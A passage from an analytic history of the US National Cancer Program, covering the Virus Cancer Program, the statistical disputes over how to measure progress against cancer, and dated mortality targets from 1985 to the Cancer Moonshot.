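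A year later the program's head, John Moloney, predicted that a vaccine would be ready for clinical trials within three to four years. The most likely candidates were vaccines against leukemias and sarcomas (cancers of tissues such as bone and muscle). But the article that reported his prediction, The Cancer Letter's *Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due In Three-Four Years; Virus Research Opportunities Described*, also outlined the program's research, which still included identifying and isolating candidate viruses for those diseases. The program had not completed the first of the task force's four steps, so the Zinder committee's criticism was justified.

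The Advisory Board adopted the committee's recommendations, and the NCI carried out many of them. By 1975 it had separated its own laboratories from the administration of contracts, set up new review committees and opened more of the work to competition. The committee had wanted the NCI to end every existing contract over three years and let the contractors compete for new ones. The larger move from contracts to grants came only after Arthur Upton, who became the NCI's director in 1977, decided to phase out contracts for basic research.

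Upton's reorganization in 1978 ended the program as a separate effort, although some contracts ran into the 1980s. The Cancer Letter's *Virology Contract Phaseout To Cut $5 Million In FY 1980* gives two reasons for the earlier cuts. The NCI's budget was no longer growing faster than inflation, and many people thought the program had done its job by building a field with enough good scientists to compete for grants. Nobody had declared the search for a vaccine a failure. Moloney, who still defended the contracts, said, "We never looked at it as directed research."

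### The argument from by-products

The program failed at its stated aim. It had not produced a cancer vaccine by 1978, and the trials Moloney predicted did not take place on his schedule. Its defenders point to what scientists learned from it. In 1982 James Watson, once a harsh critic of cancer research, complained of the "unfair public misconception" that the program had been a failure. He urged the NCI to explain how well it had used the public's money.

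The Virus Cancer Program helped with the discovery of reverse transcriptase and did much more to help other scientists follow it up. Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered the enzyme, which some viruses use to copy their genes from RNA into DNA, in 1970. Their work showed how such viruses could add their genes to a cell's own. Wade reports that neither man was receiving money from the program at the time, though it had supplied Baltimore with virus. After the discovery, the program provided $4.5 million worth of virus to scientists studying the enzyme.

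Watson's example was cancer genes, or oncogenes. Huebner had promoted the theory that cells inherit viral genes that can make them cancerous. In the 1970s Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues found that the cancer gene in Rous's chicken virus had come from a normal cell. Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that the program contributed directly to this change in thinking, and so helped overturn the viral theory its founders had based it on. They make a good case that the program was important to the field, but that does not establish how much of Bishop and Varmus's work it paid for.

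The third example is HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, which also uses reverse transcriptase. Baker quotes the NCI geneticist Stephen O'Brien, who said the money spent on the program had enabled scientists to recognize that a virus caused AIDS and to understand how it worked. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, also traced knowledge of AIDS to earlier research on viruses and cancer, but he does not mention the program in the passage Baker quotes. The tools were valuable, but nobody could have promised them for this purpose in 1964, when AIDS was unknown.

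This argument can make almost any large research program look successful. The Virus Cancer Program supported about 600 scientists and other professionals at a time, so it would have been surprising if they had discovered nothing useful. If defenders can wait twenty years and then choose the best results, the original goal hardly matters. A fairer test is what the same money would have achieved if the NCI had spent it differently. In 1971 Huebner claimed that the program had made discoveries come 10 to 20 times faster. Another scientist who knew the program well told Wade that grants could have paid for the same work at between a tenth and a sixth of the cost. Wade gives no measurements to support either estimate.

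The defenders have a stronger case on the research supplies. The NCI had planned from the early 1960s to produce better viruses, antibodies and cell cultures, and companies later sold many of the materials that it had paid contractors to develop. Even Wade's critics made an exception for these supplies. The NCI could have set targets for the supplies' quality and availability, and judged that part of the program without waiting for a vaccine.

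### The vaccines that did prevent cancer

Viruses do cause some human cancers, as the Zinder committee expected. Vaccines against hepatitis B now help prevent liver cancer, and vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV) help prevent cervical cancer and several others. Soon after the program ended, Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI found a virus that causes a rare adult leukemia. But scientists never found viruses that cause the common leukemias and sarcomas, which Moloney had hoped to prevent by vaccination. The program's managers knew they wanted to make a vaccine, but this did not help them much because they were wrong about which cancers it could prevent.

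Neither successful vaccine clearly came from the program. Baruch Blumberg discovered the hepatitis B virus while studying inherited differences in blood proteins, not while searching for cancer viruses. The HPV vaccine is more closely connected to the NCI, where Douglas Lowy and John Schiller did work that led to it. Lowy credited the institute's in-house research, according to a 2017 headline in The Cancer Letter. The Virus Cancer Program may have helped indirectly by training virologists and improving their tools.

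In 1978 Upton brought together eminent scientists, including Baltimore and Blumberg, to assess progress against cancer. According to Scheffler, Baltimore doubted that scientists could develop a useful vaccine against liver cancer before they understood how hepatitis B caused the disease. Blumberg replied that vaccines often worked without such knowledge. Baltimore then argued that even preventing every case of liver cancer in sub-Saharan Africa would not fulfill the NCI's duty to deal with cancer in the United States, and the discussion stopped there. The hepatitis B vaccine later became one of the world's most effective ways of preventing cancer.

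## The dispute over how to measure progress, 1976–1997

James Watson could defend the Virus Cancer Program by citing results that nobody had asked it to produce. Defenders of the wider cancer program could do the same, because Congress had never said how it would measure progress. Rettig, who had found the official yearly reports superficial, wanted Congress to publish its own each year, independently of the NCI. These would give the change in five-year survival for every form of cancer and how common each form was, so that readers could tell whether doctors were making progress against common cancers or only rare ones. Members of the House and Senate health subcommittees would question experts at a joint hearing.

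He also wanted NCI-funded researchers to follow a fixed format in their press releases. They would have to say whether a finding came from the laboratory, animals or patients, and estimate how long it would take to reach practice.

These reports, along with the ten-year review Rettig proposed, would have made it harder for the NCI to grade its own work. But Rettig had chosen five-year survival as the measure, and within a decade critics were arguing that this rate could rise without anyone living longer.

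### One record, several verdicts

In May 1986 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Progress Against Cancer?*, an assessment of progress since 1950 by the statisticians John Bailar and Elaine Smith. Bailar, then at Harvard, had worked for the NCI and was the first director of the cancer control program that the 1971 Act revived, according to The Cancer Letter's *Progress Measures "Adequate," Committee Says* (1988). The paper began with official figures that seemed to conflict.

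| Measure | Years | First figure | Last figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 1962–1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | Up 56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | Up 25% |
| Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 | 1962–1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | Up 9% |
| Age-adjusted new cases per 100,000 (white people only) | 1973–1981 | 368.2 | 399.4 | Up 8% |
| Relative five-year survival (white patients only) | Diagnosed 1973–1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | Up 5% |

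By choosing among such measures, they wrote, a person could convey "any impression from overwhelming success against cancer to disaster".

The number of cancer deaths is the least useful figure for judging the program. The population grew by about a quarter between 1962 and 1982, which alone would have raised deaths by the same proportion. The population also aged, which added roughly another 15 percent. Only the remaining 9 percent reflects a higher risk of dying from cancer at a given age.

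As a population ages, its cancer death rate rises even if the risk at each age stays the same. Suppose that cancer kills 100 of every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65. If 10 percent of people are over 65, the country has 190 cancer deaths per 100,000 people. If that share rises to 15 percent, it has 235, almost a quarter more. To remove this effect, statisticians calculate the death rate in each age group and then combine the rates using the same age proportions for every year, taken from a single "standard population". In this example the adjusted rate would not change.

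The choice of standard population matters when death rates are falling among the young and rising among the old, as they were for cancer. Suppose the rate in the example falls from 100 to 80 among people under 65 and rises from 1,000 to 1,100 among people over 65. Age-adjusted mortality then falls by 4 percent if 10 percent of the standard population is over 65, but rises by just over 1 percent if 20 percent is. Both calculations are correct, so a target for age-adjusted mortality needs to name its standard population.

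### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

Five-year survival is measured from the date of diagnosis, so it can improve simply because doctors find cancers earlier, an effect statisticians call lead-time bias. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explained the problem in *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987). In a simplified version of its example, a cancer always kills ten years after it begins. Patients who see a doctor when symptoms appear in the sixth year die four years later, so none of them survives for five years. If screening finds the same cancers in the fourth year, the patients die six years after diagnosis, and all of them count as five-year survivors. Five-year survival rises from zero to 100 percent, although no patient lives any longer.

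They often try to avoid it by comparing only patients whose cancers are at the same stage, or have spread equally far. But better scans can distort this comparison too. A scan may reveal that a patient who seemed to have an early cancer has an advanced one. Reclassifying such patients takes the sickest people out of the early group and adds relatively healthy ones to the advanced group, so survival rises in both groups even if every patient lives as long as before.

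Screening also finds growths that develop slowly or would never have caused harm. When doctors record these as cancers, the survival rate rises because more of the patients counted were never in danger. The reported five-year survival rate for prostate cancer rose from 43 percent in 1950 to 71 percent in 1982. GAO concluded that patients were living longer, but by considerably less than these figures suggested.

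The definition of survival could also greatly change the reported rate. The NCI preferred relative survival, which compares patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population, so that deaths from other causes do not count against cancer treatment. In the mid-1980s Congress heard that the country was about to reach a five-year survival rate of 50 percent. Bailar and Smith pointed out that this figure was for relative survival and left out nonwhite patients. Among white patients diagnosed in 1978, relative survival was 49.2 percent, but only 40.1 percent were alive five years later.

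Under the first definition, the country had almost reached the 50 percent survival rate that the campaigners had promised in 1971, but under the second it was about ten percentage points short.

### The verdict of a "qualified failure"

Bailar and Smith thought the best single measure was age-adjusted mortality from all cancers combined. Changes in screening affect death rates much less than they affect survival. Using the total also prevents people from reporting only the cancers that support their case. Death is also the outcome that matters most to the public. The NCI had chosen the same measure for its new goal of halving cancer mortality by 2000, although it still used survival to describe its past progress.

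Because age-adjusted mortality had risen, they concluded that some 35 years of effort, focused largely on treatment, "must be judged a qualified failure". They called the failure qualified because there had been real successes, including lower mortality among people under 30 and from some testicular cancers. They wanted more research on prevention, even if the NCI had to spend less on treatment research to pay for it.

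Twenty-one of the years they studied came before the National Cancer Act, so their conclusion was not strictly a verdict on the Act. But readers applied the conclusion to the campaign. The NCI's director, Vincent DeVita, told the institute's advisory board that the paper was "the most irresponsible article I have ever read", according to The Cancer Letter's *Bailar NEJM Article "Irresponsible, Purposely Misleading"* (1986).

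DeVita and David Korn of Stanford made a more careful argument in a letter to the journal, writing that for many cancers the deaths of 1982 reflected diagnosis and treatment between 1972 and 1975, or earlier. The extra money had only begun to arrive in 1972, and researchers had not yet published some of the most important results, including those from the decisive trials of additional drug treatment for breast cancer.

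Bailar and Smith replied that most patients who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis. Breast cancer was the main exception, but it caused only 9 percent of cancer deaths. They argued that any major improvement in survival by 1981 should have been visible in the 1983 figures, and it was not. This was a good answer for treatments that most patients were already receiving, but a weaker one for newer treatments. One oncologist wrote to the journal that doctors had not widely used the additional breast cancer drugs until the 1980s.

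### Which deaths should count

Other critics objected to combining all ages. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, compared death rates in 1950 and 1980 and found that cancer mortality had fallen in every age group under 50. It fell by 31 percent among people aged 30 to 34, for example, but rose by 21 percent among those aged 65 to 69. They also suspected that some of the increase among older people was not real, because doctors in 1950 more often blamed old people's deaths on senility.

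Bailar and Smith answered that the percentages were misleading. Cancer deaths had fallen by about 8 per 100,000 among people in their early thirties but had risen by 125 per 100,000 among people in their late sixties. A letter from the Food and Drug Administration proposed counting the years of life lost to cancer before age 65, which had fallen by 4 percent between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that this measure treated some lives as worth less than others and did not count deaths after 65.

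Better data could have settled how many old people died of cancer in 1950, but not how much the death of a 70-year-old should count against the program. Many people would reasonably give extra weight to saving a child, but Congress needed to tell the NCI if it wanted the institute to do the same.

Lung cancer raised a similar problem. Excluding it turned the 8 percent rise in age-adjusted cancer mortality since 1950 into a 13 percent fall. Bailar and Smith replied that anyone who left out lung cancer because smoking had caused the increase should also leave out stomach and cervical cancer, whose decline owed little to better treatment. Without all three, mortality hardly changed, from 130.1 per 100,000 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980.

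Their calculation makes it hard to claim that treatment had greatly reduced deaths from the remaining cancers, but it doesn't settle whether the program was to blame for lung cancer. Peter Greenwald, who ran the NCI's division of prevention and control, argued that research had already shown tobacco causes cancer. In the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*, he said the problem was not deficient research but "a question of society taking the necessary steps". He thought no single statistic could sum up the program, and that the evidence as a whole indicated "cautious success and not failure".

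Greenwald's defense fits the NCI's own goal, in which it promised only the means of reducing cancer. Scientists had found the means to prevent most lung cancer, but millions of people kept smoking. Bailar and Smith applied a stricter standard, under which a research program that did not lower overall death rates "is not successful, whatever its other accomplishments". Congress had never said whether the program was responsible for finding ways to prevent cancer or for getting people to use them.

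Lung cancer was an awkward example for Bailar and Smith too. They cited it as the best illustration of the failure of treatment. But David Mann, a Massachusetts doctor, wrote to the journal that it was also the best example of the failure of prevention, because people had known for 22 years how to avoid it.

### Richard Doll and the GAO try again

The British epidemiologist Richard Doll, who had helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, agreed with Bailar and Smith that mortality was the right measure. But in an article also called *Progress Against Cancer* (1989), he called their assessment "profoundly wrong" because they had combined all ages. A cancer in a 75-year-old may result from something that happened half a century earlier. Doll thought recent progress would show up first among the young, whose risks depend on recent conditions.

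He found that cancer mortality under age 20 had fallen by about 40 percent in England and Wales since the early 1950s and by 46 percent among white Americans, and he credited almost all of this to better treatment. For adults aged 20 to 44 he used figures from England and Wales, counting each type of cancer separately for men and women. Mortality had fallen by more than 10 percent in 28 of the 49 categories and risen by more than 10 percent in 13. He concluded that "we are clearly winning the war."

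Doll's method was better for predicting deaths, especially from lung cancer. Mortality from it had fallen by 55 percent among men aged 20 to 44, mainly because they smoked less, and they would probably carry some of this advantage into old age. The method was less useful for judging the research. Stomach cancer, for example, had declined in nearly every developed country, and Doll called the cause a mystery.

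Most of his evidence also came from England and Wales, which the National Cancer Act did not cover. When he calculated mortality at all ages there, as Bailar and Smith had done for the United States, the trend for both sexes combined was very similar to the American one. World Health Organization officials had reported much the same pattern across 28 developed countries, where age-adjusted cancer mortality rose by 19 percent among men and fell by 2 percent among women between 1960 and 1980.

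If countries with very different research programs had similar death rates, those rates were weak evidence of what the American program had achieved. The program may still have helped, because doctors everywhere can use American discoveries, but neither "losing the war" nor "winning the war" measured its own effect.

In April 1985 a House subcommittee under Ted Weiss, a New York Democrat, asked GAO the narrower question of whether cancer patients were really living longer. GAO studied twelve common cancers between 1950 and 1982 and interviewed panels of specialists about each. For each cancer it asked whether the reported survival rates fitted the trends in cases and deaths, whether doctors had changed their practice in ways that could extend life, and whether the figures were likely to be biased. It accepted that survival had really improved if at least two of the three answers supported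 that conclusion.

By this test, survival had improved for every cancer except stomach cancer. The reported survival rate for stomach cancer had risen from 12 to 16 percent, but cases and deaths had fallen equally sharply and treatment had not improved. For most other cancers, the gains were modest or smaller than the published rates suggested. Survival had improved dramatically only for acute leukemias and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, which were almost always fatal in 1950 but doctors could now often cure.

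GAO declined to say whether this amounted to progress overall. Many more people were surviving than in 1950, but the largest gains had come in less common cancers, so the additional survivors were a small share of all patients. The Los Angeles Times' *Early Detection, Diagnosis Cited in Cancer Gains* reported that Weiss said the study raised "serious questions" about the billion-dollar program, and that NCI officials hotly denied it. The health department dismissed the report as "opinion, not fact" but agreed to describe the biases in its future publications on survival.

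The department's criticism was reasonable, since the study did not estimate how much longer patients were living and relied partly on expert judgment. The experts worked at cancer centers and so had some reason to see progress, which makes their modest conclusions more convincing.

A later study partly tested DeVita and Korn's argument about delays. Doll reported that, by the late 1980s, combined trial results showed chemotherapy for early breast cancer cut the yearly odds of death by about 22 percent among women under 50. But GAO's *Breast Cancer* (1989) found no detectable improvement since 1975 in the survival of premenopausal women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and GAO asked the health department to find out why. Either the national data were too poor to show the benefit or too few women were getting it, and waiting longer would not necessarily have solved either problem.

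### A committee to choose the yardstick

In 1987 the Senate Appropriations Committee asked for an outside panel to recommend how to measure progress against cancer. The NCI convened the panel under Lester Breslow, a public health expert at UCLA, and its members included Bailar. The Cancer Letter reported that the Senate had also wanted at least one non-expert member of the public, but that everyone chosen worked in cancer or a related field.

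The committee sent its report to the Senate in 1988 and published a version in a journal as *Measurement of progress against cancer* (1990). Its conclusions partly supported both sides of the dispute. The committee called mortality the ultimate measure of the impact of cancer and warned that several biases could affect survival rates. It also thought that figures for all cancers combined should generally appear alongside those for particular cancers and groups of people.

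The committee then recommended a second set of measures, of things that might reduce cancer in the future, such as less smoking, more screening and new scientific knowledge. Some of these are good early indicators. A fall in smoking reliably leads to fewer lung cancers, so it would be foolish to wait decades for the death rate to confirm it. It is much less certain that a laboratory discovery will reduce deaths, and the committee urged the NCI to be realistic about this. But a program can nearly always show some new knowledge, so a progress report that gives it much weight will rarely be discouraging.

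The committee proposed a national "profile of progress" every three to five years. It left the timing to the NCI, whereas Rettig had wanted Congress to publish figures independently. Almost two decades after the Act, Congress had asked the committee which measures to use but had not asked it to judge whether the country had made progress.

### The argument resumes in 1997

Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik, a medical student at the University of Chicago. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) started from 1970, so its figures fitted the period of the National Cancer Act much better. Age-adjusted mortality rose 6 percent, from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to 200.9 in 1994. It peaked in 1991 and then fell by 1 percent.

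Bailar and Gornik saw "little reason to change" the conclusion of the 1986 paper. The new figures also weakened the claim that it had been published too soon, since mortality was 2.7 percent higher in 1994 than in 1982. But they expected the recent decline in mortality to continue, mostly because of less smoking and earlier detection.

Mortality trends still differed by age, with rates down by about a quarter among people under 55 and up by 15 to 20 percent among older people. Death rates from the main childhood cancers had fallen by about half, which Bailar and Gornik credited entirely to treatment. But only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993 were under 15, so even saving all of them would hardly have changed the total.

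The choice of standard population now affected the reported trend in cancer mortality. Bailar and Gornik used the 1990 population. The health department and the American Cancer Society had recently announced a decline using the 1940 and 1970 populations, which were younger and so gave more weight to the age groups in which mortality was falling. The University of Chicago Chronicle's *Researchers call for major shift in cancer research* (1997) reported that two earlier studies had found the same decline but overstated it.

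Bailar and Gornik too quickly dismissed the objection that mortality was flat because better treatment had offset a rise in the number of cases. They thought this was unlikely but also "irrelevant anyway", because the death rate was what mattered. The death rate is what matters for judging how much harm cancer does, but anyone deciding whether to cut treatment research needs to know how many people would have died without that research.

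The reaction concerned money as much as statistics. In The Cancer Letter's *In Aftermath Of NEJM Article, Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer* (1997), the researcher Donald Coffey complained of sensationalism, and the patient advocate Ellen Stovall called for more funding for all cancer research. Bailar described the figure in a call to shift two-thirds of the money as a "rubber number".

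### What a criterion fixed in 1971 would have settled

If Congress had written a measure of progress into the National Cancer Act, the two sides could not have chosen their own after seeing the results. Whether the program succeeded would have depended heavily on the measure Congress picked. In 1994 the program would clearly have failed a requirement to bring age-adjusted mortality below its 1970 level, but at about the same time it would have met a requirement to halve mortality from childhood cancers. A promise that half of all patients would survive five years would have led to an argument in the 1980s, unless the law had also specified which patients it covered and whether it meant relative survival.

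The choice of measure would also have influenced what the NCI did. With a survival target, its managers could have improved their results by encouraging doctors to find more harmless growths. A mortality target would have been harder to meet this way, which is a strong reason to prefer it. But by 1971 smoking had been driving up lung cancer deaths for decades, and no treatment was likely to reverse that quickly. A sensible law would have set separate targets for smoking, cancers that doctors could already treat well, and perhaps all other cancers together.

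Even then, people would have disagreed about what caused the result. Mortality could fall because people stopped smoking or because fewer developed stomach cancer, whatever the NCI did. It could also rise for reasons outside the program. Mann suggested that with fewer people dying of heart disease, more were living long enough to die of cancer. The Senate committee reported that many experts thought this had little effect on age-adjusted rates, but it still asked for more research on the question.

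Congress also would not have known from a missed target what to change, because experts disagreed about where the money should go. Bailar wanted to move money from treatment to prevention. Two cancer doctors who wrote to the journal in 1986 agreed that the emphasis on treatment had been a mistake, but they wanted the money to go to basic research because they thought nobody could prevent most cancers without first understanding them. DeVita and Korn wanted enough money for treatment, prevention and basic research.

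A fixed criterion would at least have made clear what Congress expected. In 1999 the President's Cancer Panel was still asking what the program's creators had intended. *Genesis and Evolution of the National Cancer Program* (1999), from one of the panel's meetings, reported that the program's purpose was not always clear even to people closely involved in the fight against cancer.

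## Dated targets for cancer deaths, from 1985 to the Cancer Moonshot

The NCI set a target of halving cancer mortality by 2000 while Bailar and his critics were still arguing about how to measure progress. It had committed itself to the target by January 1984, according to the headline of The Cancer Letter's *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000*. In July 1985 its advisory board approved a report on how to meet it.

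### Half of which death rate?

The NCI's staff proposed halving "the projected cancer mortality rate" for 2000, according to a report excerpted in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*. They expected the rate to keep rising, mainly because of lung cancer, so half of the projected rate was an easier target than half of the current one. If the projection was 20 percent above the 1985 rate, for example, a fall of 40 percent from 1985 would have met the target. In 1986, however, DeVita's *The Next Fifteen Years* described the goal as half of the 1980 level.

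The staff derived the target by estimating what would happen if the country made full use of what doctors already knew. Their objectives were to cut the share of adults who smoked from 34 percent to 15 percent, get Americans to eat much less fat, and raise the share of women aged 40 to 70 who had a yearly mammogram and breast examination to 80 percent. At the time, only 15 percent of these women were having mammograms. The staff assumed that treatment would improve steadily, without breakthroughs.

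DeVita published a rough breakdown in which halving the share of people who smoked by 1990 would cut the death rate by 15 percent, screening for breast and cervical cancer by 3 percent, wider use of the best existing treatments by 10 to 15 percent, and treatment advances already in sight by another 10 percent. These add up to 38 to 43 percent. The rest of the planned reduction presumably had to come from diet, for which he gave no figure. The staff had cited an estimate that diet caused 35 percent of cancer deaths, but the plausible range was 10 to 70 percent, and trials of dietary changes were still under way.

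The treatment assumption was also optimistic. The staff's calculation required survival to improve by 1.5 percent every year, but their own figures showed a much slower rise in five-year survival, from 48 percent for patients diagnosed in 1973–75 to just over 49 percent for those diagnosed in 1976–81.

By 1989 Peter Greenwald, who had helped draft the goals, was telling reporters that cancer deaths could still be cut by half, "or perhaps one-quarter", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'War on Cancer' Strategy Challenged by Critics*. Bailar saw "no hope whatever" of this. Three years later the NCI's own advisers on prevention reviewed the objectives. The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Begins Reassessment Of Year 2000 Goals* reported that their chairman, Alfred Haynes, called the objectives motivating and useful but "wishful thinking". The share of adults who smoked had fallen to about 25 percent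 by 1990, and 40 percent of women were having mammograms. Despite these improvements, Greenwald now expected only modest decreases in mortality before 2000.

The advisers learned at about the same time that the president's budget would cut $15 million from cancer prevention and control, even though the government's main cancer target depended on prevention. An anti-smoking program that was due to grow by 40 percent would get no increase. Nobody at the meeting could find out who had made the cut.

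The age-adjusted cancer death rate was 210.0 per 100,000 in 1984, peaked at 215.4 in 1991 and fell to 202.8 by 1999, about 3 percent below the 1984 rate, according to Bailar's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* in Issues in Science and Technology. The NCI stopped mentioning the goal well before 2000, after critics accused it of promising too much, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). DeVita left the institute in 1988, and his successors set no deadlines. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* concludes that the effort to carry out the report was too small to have much effect on smoking, but credits the report with prompting new research and partnerships.

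The health department set a much easier target for the same year, a cancer death rate of 130 per 100,000. (This figure is not comparable with Bailar's because the department evidently used a different standard population.) The country met the target in 1995, according to a review of the department's Healthy People 2000 objectives. The department's target for black Americans was a 4 percent fall, from 182 to 175, and the rate had already reached 172. A target that requires so small a change, and that the country can meet five years early, does little to speed up progress.

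### The American Cancer Society marks its own work

In 1996 the board of the American Cancer Society (ACS), the country's largest cancer charity, challenged the United States to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. Two years later it added a goal of cutting the rate of new cases by 25 percent from its 1992 level.

After the board had set the goals, Byers and colleagues (1999) tested them in *The American Cancer Society challenge goals* by forecasting how far smoking and other risk factors would decline and how many deaths that would prevent. On current trends, mortality would fall by 21 percent by 2015. If the country redoubled its efforts against known risks, it would fall by 29 percent, about 60 percent of the goal. Reaching the full goal would require new discoveries, quickly applied.

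The death rate fell by 26 percent, a figure between the two forecasts. When the period ended, the American Cancer Society (2016) published a review, also led by Byers, that broke the result down by type of cancer.

| Cancer | Fall in death rate among men, 1990–2015 | Fall among women |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 45% | 8% |
| Colorectal | 47% | 44% |
| Prostate | 53% | – |
| Breast | – | 39% |
| All other cancers | 13% | 17% |
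| All cancers | 32% | 22% |

The 2015 figures were extrapolated from data for 2010 to 2014. *The American Cancer Society challenge goal to reduce US cancer mortality* (Byers, Wender and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the country came closest to the goal for cancers that it had effective ways to prevent, detect early or treat. It met the goal for prostate cancer.

Progress toward the goal for new cases was better. The American Cancer Society's *2016 Progress Report* (2016) projected a fall of 24.6 percent by 2015, almost exactly what the board had asked for. Choosing 1992 as the starting year helped, because the rate of new cases peaked that year, according to the American Cancer Society (2007).

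The society called its half-met mortality goal a "glass half full", which was generous. But it published figures showing where the country had fallen short, while the NCI had stopped talking about its own missed goal. The society also had less to lose, because it had challenged the whole country, so no official's job or budget depended on the result.

The American Cancer Society instead based its next target on the progress of college graduates, who smoke less and get better care. Their cancer death rate had been falling by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the whole population. The society's researchers calculated that if everyone matched the graduates' pace from 2020, the death rate would fall by 38 percent between 2015 and 2035. The American Cancer Society (2019) rounded this to 40 percent. At the old pace the rate would fall by about 26 percent, so reaching the target would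 require faster progress, though at a pace millions of Americans have already achieved.

### A promise to end death from cancer

On February 11, 2003, the NCI's new director, Andrew von Eschenbach, told his advisory board that the institute would "eliminate the suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015. The board members did not discuss the target, which he compared to putting a man on the moon in a decade.

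The half of von Eschenbach's pledge about deaths was clear, since anyone can tell whether people are still dying of cancer. Unlike the National Cancer Act, the pledge had a condition, a test and a date, but von Eschenbach had no known way to fulfill it.

He argued that knowledge was growing exponentially. In an interview with the NCI's newsletter, transcribed by Miller (2003) under the title *2015*, he compared this growth to a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million by day 30. As evidence, he said the number of published papers on cancer had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. But at that rate the number doubles only about every nine years, so it would have grown about two and a half times by 2015, and more papers need not mean fewer deaths.

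He also softened the goal in the same interview. He said a cure was unnecessary because patients could live with cancer as a manageable disease, and he spoke of ending "premature death", which leaves room to argue about which deaths are premature.

When the board returned to the subject in June, the surgeon Susan Love asked, "how are you going to measure it?" Von Eschenbach answered that the measures had yet to be developed, though he expected deaths from cancer eventually to reach zero. He would not write a plan either, preferring a continuous planning process whose motto was "ready, fire, steer", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). (The institute did publish a strategic plan in 2006, as Oncology NEWS International's *NCI Outlines Strategies to End Ca Death by 2015* reported.)

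Larry Norton, a breast cancer specialist on the board, made the best case for the pledge. He reminded his colleagues that new drugs had quickly made childhood leukemia, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer highly curable, when each had once been almost always fatal. This is a fair reason to expect surprises, but each of those successes concerned one fairly uncommon cancer, and the pledge required similar success against all cancers within twelve years.

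The historian of science Robert Cook-Deegan warned at the outset that the pledge "invites regret in 2016". According to The Cancer Letter, the Nobel laureate Paul Nurse wrote in January 2006 that the pledge could not be justified "even as a statement of aspiration", because scientists who failed to deliver would lose the trust of politicians and the public.

By then the pledge was already weakening. In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would cost to reach the goal five years sooner. *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach* put the figure at an extra $4.2 billion over five years, but cautioned that with that money the end of suffering and death "may not be fully achievable by 2010". Von Eschenbach now discussed raising the survival rate to 90 percent, a measure that can improve without anyone living longer. The next year he explained in the NCI Cancer Bulletin that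 the institute had expected growing budgets when it announced the goal. This was a weak excuse, since when he made the pledge the administration had proposed an increase of only 3.5 percent for the coming year.

Von Eschenbach left in 2006 to run the Food and Drug Administration. His successor, John Niederhuber, had told him in 2003, as chair of the advisory board, "we are behind you". In *Niederhuber Favors Hands-On Management, Revives Old NCI Organizational Structure*, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006) asked Niederhuber whether 2015 was still the goal. He replied that nobody really knew when it would happen. They asked when the NCI would take the goal off its website if it was no longer literal, and he said, "I think I've said what I want to say about this."

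Cancer killed nearly 610,000 Americans in 2018, about 40,000 more than the NCI had expected to die in 2005.

### The fiftieth anniversary and the two Moonshots

In 2016 Vice President Joe Biden, whose son Beau had died of brain cancer the year before, took charge of a new federal effort called the Cancer Moonshot. Its mission was to speed up progress against cancer, with no defined endpoint, but its funding was set at $1.8 billion over seven years. By February 2022 only $400 million remained, to cover that year and the next, according to Medical Xpress' *Biden relaunches cancer 'moonshot' to halve death rate* (2022).

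The National Cancer Act turned fifty in December 2021. In *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*, written with the anniversary in mind, Arnold Kaluzny and Donna O'Brien judged the program mainly by what it had built. They praised the network that let community doctors enroll patients in NCI trials, and the large studies that showed which kinds of screening worked. In one trial, screening had cut deaths from colorectal cancer by 26 percent after 15 years but had no significant effect on deaths from prostate, lung or ovarian cancer. They also acknowledged that the Institute of Medicine had declared cancer care delivery "in crisis" in 2013. Kaluzny and O'Brien had taken part in some of the decisions they described, so their verdict is partly that of insiders. Schmidt had defended the program in much the same way in the 1970s.

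Six weeks after the anniversary, Biden, now president, relaunched the Moonshot. In *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022), the White House promised to cut the cancer death rate "by at least 50 percent over the next 25 years". It cited recent progress in treatment and diagnosis and the lessons of the COVID-19 pandemic as grounds for the target. The baseline was "today's age-adjusted death rate" (quoted in LAist, 2022), so this target avoided the confusion of the 1980s.

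The American Cancer Society had called for the same 50 percent fall in 25 years in 1996, and the country had achieved about half of it. Meeting the new goal requires the death rate to fall by 2.7 percent a year. At the 1.5 percent a year of 2001 to 2015, it would fall by less than a third. If everyone's death rate fell at the college graduates' 2.6 percent a year, the national rate would fall by 48 percent, which makes the goal ambitious but not absurd. *Shooting for the Moon*, a Canadian modelling study by Banik, Ruan and colleagues, gives a more cautious estimate that existing measures could prevent around 30 percent of Canada's cancer deaths by 2050.

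People still misread the goal, which is to halve the death rate. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented*, a study of how more screening could help to meet it, describes it as halving the number of deaths, which would be far harder because the population is growing and aging. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* (Weir, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) predicted that between 2007 and 2020 the death rate would fall while the number of men dying of cancer rose by 15 percent.

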